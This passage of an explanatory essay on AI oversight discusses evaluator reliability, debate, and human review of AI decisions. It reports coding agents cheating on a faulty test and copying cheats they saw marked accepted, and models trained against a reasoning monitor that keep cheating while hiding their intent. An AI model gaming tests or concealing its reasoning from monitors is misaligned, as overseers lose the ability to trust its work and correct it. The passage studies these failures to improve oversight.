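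When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of one another's earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

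In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the cheating agents. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 cheated too, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. They could still learn how to pass from the rejected code. Vaid suggests removing such code from the record, but did not test this.

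An honest agent's warning in the team chat helped much more if it came before the check had accepted a cheat. Once the check had labelled a cheat "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. A wrong acceptance therefore does more harm in a team than with a single agent, because other agents treat it as permission. Vaid recommends withholding the "accepted" label until code has also passed hidden tests.

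The agents that copied others in Vaid's experiments were writing code, and the one kind of evaluator in the study did its job almost perfectly without seeing other reviewers' verdicts. The experiments therefore don't show whether teams of AI evaluators would corrupt one another in the same way. Judges that read one another's lenient scores might become lenient themselves, but testing that would need its own experiment. The results do imply that testing an agent only by itself can miss how it behaves in a team, and that a judge with a high catch rate doesn't contain a problem if other agents can still read what it caught.

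Vaid also relied on model judges to confirm which programs were cheats. This reliance is less of a concern because passing a test that no correct program could pass already made a program suspect.

### Proof checkers

Some automatic evaluators have almost none of these weaknesses. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, or proofs about software, in a form that a computer can check. A small core program verifies that each step follows from the ones before it. Style, length, confidence and authorship don't affect the result, so a proof that passes is just as reliable if an untrusted model wrote it. Lean can also list the assumptions a proof relies on, which makes it easy to spot a proof that assumes its conclusion.

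The checker confirms only that the proof supports the statement as written. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and a model proves that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, so the company also needed to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Definitions can also mislead. In Lean's standard mathematical library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a theorem about fractions may cover cases its reader did not have in mind.

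People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions to confirm that they express what was intended. This is often far less work than reading the proof, though the statement can be long for a large piece of software. Nobody had made this kind of check on Vaid's faulty test, which ran exactly as written and rejected every correct program.

Proof checkers can't replace judges for most of what Petri looks for, because nobody knows how to write "this reply encourages a delusion" as a precise mathematical statement. Proof checkers are most useful where a developer can state a safety requirement mathematically, such as a claim that a program will never read memory it shouldn't.

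### Training against the judge

A developer with a judge that detects bad behaviour will naturally want to train the model to get better scores from it. This is a form of Goodharting, because training rewards anything that satisfies the judge, not only good behaviour. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor that could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. A 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that models can learn this concealment even when training penalises only their final actions, and that it can carry over to new tasks.

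Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some judges out of training and using them only to check the result. This works less well if the judges share blind spots, because a model that has learned to satisfy one may satisfy the others too. Petri has a similar problem because its seeds and scoring guide are public. Outsiders can inspect them for flaws, but a developer can also train on them. A public evaluator could keep a private set of seeds for this reason, but everyone else would then have to trust the evaluator.

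Training can also invalidate the correction for a judge's errors. Suppose the judge in the earlier example flags 6% of outputs before training and 4.5% afterwards. With the old error rates, the formula implies that bad outputs have fallen by half, from 3.9% to 1.9%. But if the model has learned to produce bad outputs that the judge misses, and the catch rate has dropped from 80% to 40%, the true rate is 4.1% and the model is no better than before. Because the flag rate is the same in both cases, people have to label a new sample of the trained model's outputs, including some that the judge passed, to tell them apart.

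## People who decide with AI assistance: debate, critique and human review

A person can make the final decision without doing all the checking. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. In human review, a system recommends or makes a decision and a person can overrule it. Researchers hope debate will let people supervise systems that know more than they do, but have so far tried it only in experiments. Human review is already common in hiring, lending and medicine, and trials show that reviewers often accept a machine's mistakes.

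### How a debate could help a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a system answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Only the winner earns a reward, so each copy gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

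"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought about passports, but can easily judge this last point.

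Debaters can narrow some very large questions in the same way. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million (there are 78,498). The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

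In theory, a judge limited to quick calculations could use a debate between perfect players to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one system's answer without an opponent can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The original proof assumed that the honest debater could run calculations of exponential length, which no real system can do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even if its opponent can use exponentially many.

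Human judges don't follow a fixed algorithm, so the case for debate with them rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test. A liar has to keep a false story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can understand. The claim fails if seeing the flaw takes specialist knowledge, or if the judge finds the liar's excuse as convincing as the accusation.

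Critique is a simpler arrangement in which one system answers and another looks for flaws in the answer. The judge doesn't have to find the flaws, but the critic can invent some. Irving and colleagues therefore see debate as the natural extension of critique, in which the first system can answer the critic and the critic can respond.

### Experiments with human judges

The best-known early success is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Two AI debaters who had the text argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

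Two later experiments used claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

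| Task | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stories the judges couldn't read (2024) | 88%, compared with 60% unaided | 78%, compared with 60% unaided |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | Rose from 63.2% to 70.1% | Fell from 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Science and technology claims (2026) | Rose from 41.3% to 57.6% | Fell from 51.3% to 48.8% |

Debate did best in all three, but the 2026 result is weaker than it looks. The judges in the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their gain may be a return towards that level. The percentages imply only about 92 people in that group and 80 in the other, so the gap between the final scores, 58% and 49%, could easily be chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the final score to 65%, but letting the judges discuss the debate with one another brought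 no improvement.

All three experiments compared debate with an adviser that was wrong half the time, which is worse than most people would expect from a good AI system. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a system that was right on three of every four questions, and they told participants that it was right most of the time. The 192 participants gave their own answers to questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and then questioned the system. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers.

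Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accepting the system's answer every time would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the system was wrong, but less willing to follow it in general. This tradeoff may still be worth making, because an overseer's job is to catch the system's errors, and always deferring to a system that was trying to deceive would be disastrous.

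In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people use the internet to check a model's long answers. Some participants also got the model's own guidance on how to test its claims, a mild form of self-critique, but the guidance brought no overall benefit. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

A dishonest debater can also exploit the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim that would influence how people judged everything after it. Across 369 participants, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them. If the honest side would otherwise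 win 60% of the time, a shift of that size against it would reduce this to about 51%.

The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average trick might be less effective than those tested. But a system trained to win debates would also keep the tricks that worked. The experiment was too small to show which of the four tricks mattered.

### What debate depends on

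Debate seems to depend most on evidence that the judge can check. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could make up a different story. In a scientific dispute, experimental data or a trusted reference work might serve the same purpose as those quotations. Someone would have to guarantee that evidence, and much of the knowledge in an advanced model has no source to quote.

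The debaters also need to know more than the judge. Summarising earlier work, Carro and colleagues report that debate helps fairly reliably when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, and much less reliably when the debaters and the judge have the same information. That result came mostly from AI judges. In their own tests, debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. This is a further problem for automated judges, whose error rates evaluators already struggle to measure.

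However, too large an advantage makes oversight less reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites simulations from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) in which debate did better than three other methods of oversight at a fixed gap in ability. But every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. The simulations also assumed that both debaters would argue in earnest. Two copies of one model might instead collude to hide a flaw from the judge. Rewarding only the winner is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the models are trying to win.

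Judges who don't know the subject most need help, and may also be the easiest to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in conversations with a single AI system, arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people unsure of the answer. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people already confident of the truth. A debate gives the unsure judge an opponent's reply to each falsehood, but the judge still has to recognise which debater is right.

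An institution could reduce the damage by accepting only confident verdicts and sending the rest to an expert. In the science-fiction debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. In the 2026 experiment, only 28% of verdicts met a threshold of 85%, and a quarter of those were wrong. An institution would need to test such a rule on its own cases before relying on it.

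### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

Unlike a debate judge, who hears a case against each answer, a reviewer usually sees a single recommendation. *Automation bias*, a 2012 review of 74 studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. If doctors working alone misjudged 20% of cases, for example, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

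Some later experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A real product with so many errors might lose its users' trust, so these figures probably don't apply directly to hospitals.

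Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

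Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations included errors. Those errors affected only half the cases, so the loss on the affected cases was probably about twice the average, or some 23 points. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70% used them, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better without it.

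The problem may get worse as AI systems improve. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct decisions in a row is badly prepared to catch an error in the next one. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that a better system gives people more reason to stop paying attention, so a team can sometimes perform better with a weaker one.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people would stop a system from discriminating. Most of the team worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done in an earlier task.

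Some of the professionals worked alone. Others got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told them which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warning made no difference: the professionals followed both systems equally often, in 55% of cases according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. This figure doesn't show blind obedience, because with two applicants to choose from, people who ignored the advice would also agree with it about half the time.

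The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. Reviewers could overrule the fair system to suit these preferences, so a reviewer can fail by rejecting a good recommendation as well as by accepting a bad one. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the system.

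### Whether human oversight excuses bad systems

European law relies heavily on human reviewers. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable.

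Suppose a welfare office wants to use fraud-detection software that wrongly flags many honest claimants. If a human reviewer makes every final decision, the office can point to that instead of defending the software's error rate. But if the reviewer approves nearly every flag, claimants are no safer, and the office and its supplier can blame the reviewer for each mistake. Green would require the agency to justify using the software at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the software.

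One reply is that human oversight sometimes works. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites British child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. But it also reports the writers' own experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article concludes that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. This is close to Green's demand for evidence, and leaves open whether a system that passes should be used.

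Defenders of human review can also point out that people discriminate and make mistakes without any help from a machine. Removing either the reviewer or the machine leaves the other's errors in place. This is a good reason to compare the person, the machine and the two together before choosing, but not to assume that the combination is best. A review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

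Another argument for human review is that it makes someone responsible for the decision. When Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". A named doctor can explain a decision and lose a licence over it. Holding the doctor responsible is valuable if they had a real chance to prevent the mistake, but unfair if they had a minute to approve each case.

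### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

A pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to new patients, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the doctor reviews the system's decisions after it has made them. After that, the doctor checks a weekly sample.

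An earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers only prescription renewals. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system may act alone, then check a random sample of about 10% of later renewals. The agreement from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, is wary even of this apparently modest step and calls the state's approach a flawed playbook.

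In Nolla's pilot, advance approval can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. Later review can only correct it, and reviewing only a weekly sample leaves most patients' prescriptions unchecked. These limits are easier to accept because the treatments are low-risk; they would be harder to accept for drugs such as blood thinners.

The early stages also provide less reassurance than they seem to. If 1% of the system's decisions are wrong, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 contain no errors. Even if the doctor finds no errors in 500 decisions, the error rate could still be 0.6%, or 1.2% if the doctor misses half the errors.

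A weekly sample is weaker still. Suppose the doctor checks 50 decisions a week and 1% of all decisions are wrong. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is

*1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%*

If the doctor misses half the errors, each decision has only a 0.5% chance of producing a detected error, and the chance of catching at least one falls to

*1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%*

Over ten weeks, the chance of catching at least one error rises to about 92%. But if the system issues 2,000 prescriptions a week, about 200 patients will have received a wrong one by then. Unlike a fixed number of reviews, a percentage sample grows with the service. At 2,000 prescriptions a week, a 10% sample like Doctronic's would cover 200 decisions and catch an error in 63% of weeks, even if the reviewing doctor missed half the errors.

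The state also has to decide what should happen when a doctor finds an error. It could bring back approval of every prescription after one error in a week's sample of 50, or only after two.

| True error rate | Rule | Chance of triggering it in a week | If the doctor misses half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One error | 39% | 22% |
| 1% | Two errors | 9% | 3% |
| 5% | One error | 92% | 72% |
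| 5% | Two errors | 72% | 36% |

If the state considers a 1% error rate tolerable, the one-error rule will often bring back full review unnecessarily. The two-error rule avoids most of these false alarms, but with an inattentive doctor it would miss a rise to 5% in nearly two weeks out of three. A sensible compromise would be to check more cases after one ordinary error and return to full approval after a second, or after any error that could seriously hurt someone.

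### Making human review work better

One remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This stops the recommendation from directing their attention, and any disagreement identifies a case that needs a second opinion. But it takes up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, so it suits samples and high-stakes cases best. Reviewers may still defer to the machine afterwards. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, all participants gave their own answer first but still moved strongly towards the system's answer, including when it was wrong.

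Planted errors measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security does something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Utah could slip known bad prescriptions into the doctor's weekly sample, while making sure none could reach a pharmacy. If the doctor caught 20 out of 40, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 35% and 65%. The state could then use this to correct its estimate of the system's error rate, much as evaluators do for model judges. But the planted cases have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or they will measure the wrong skill.

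Warnings can help too. In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with the help of ChatGPT recommendations, some of which again contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average verdict of three other models. The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial can't separate the effects of the two warnings, and the traffic-light ratings would be misleading wherever the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake. Explaining recommendations is less reliable, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

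None of these measures helps a reviewer who has no time to use them. Someone who must check 50 cases in an hour has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to read a recommendation but not a patient's history. Reviewers also need permission to disagree. If a bank counts each overruled recommendation against its staff, they will soon stop overruling the system. A reviewer who keeps finding the same fault should be able to suspend the system, because rejecting individual cases doesn't protect people whose cases aren't reviewed. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data might have shown the Italian and German professionals how often they favoured their compatriots.

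Appeals let the person affected add information that the system and the reviewer may not have had. A patient can report that a cream made a rash worse, and a claimant can produce a missing payslip. Whoever hears the appeal should first look at the case without the system's recommendation, or the same bias may affect the second decision. Appeals are less useful against errors that people can't see. A rejected applicant rarely learns that a system marked them down for their nationality, so a right of appeal would have exposed little of the discrimination in the European experiment unless the employer also had to disclose its reasons.
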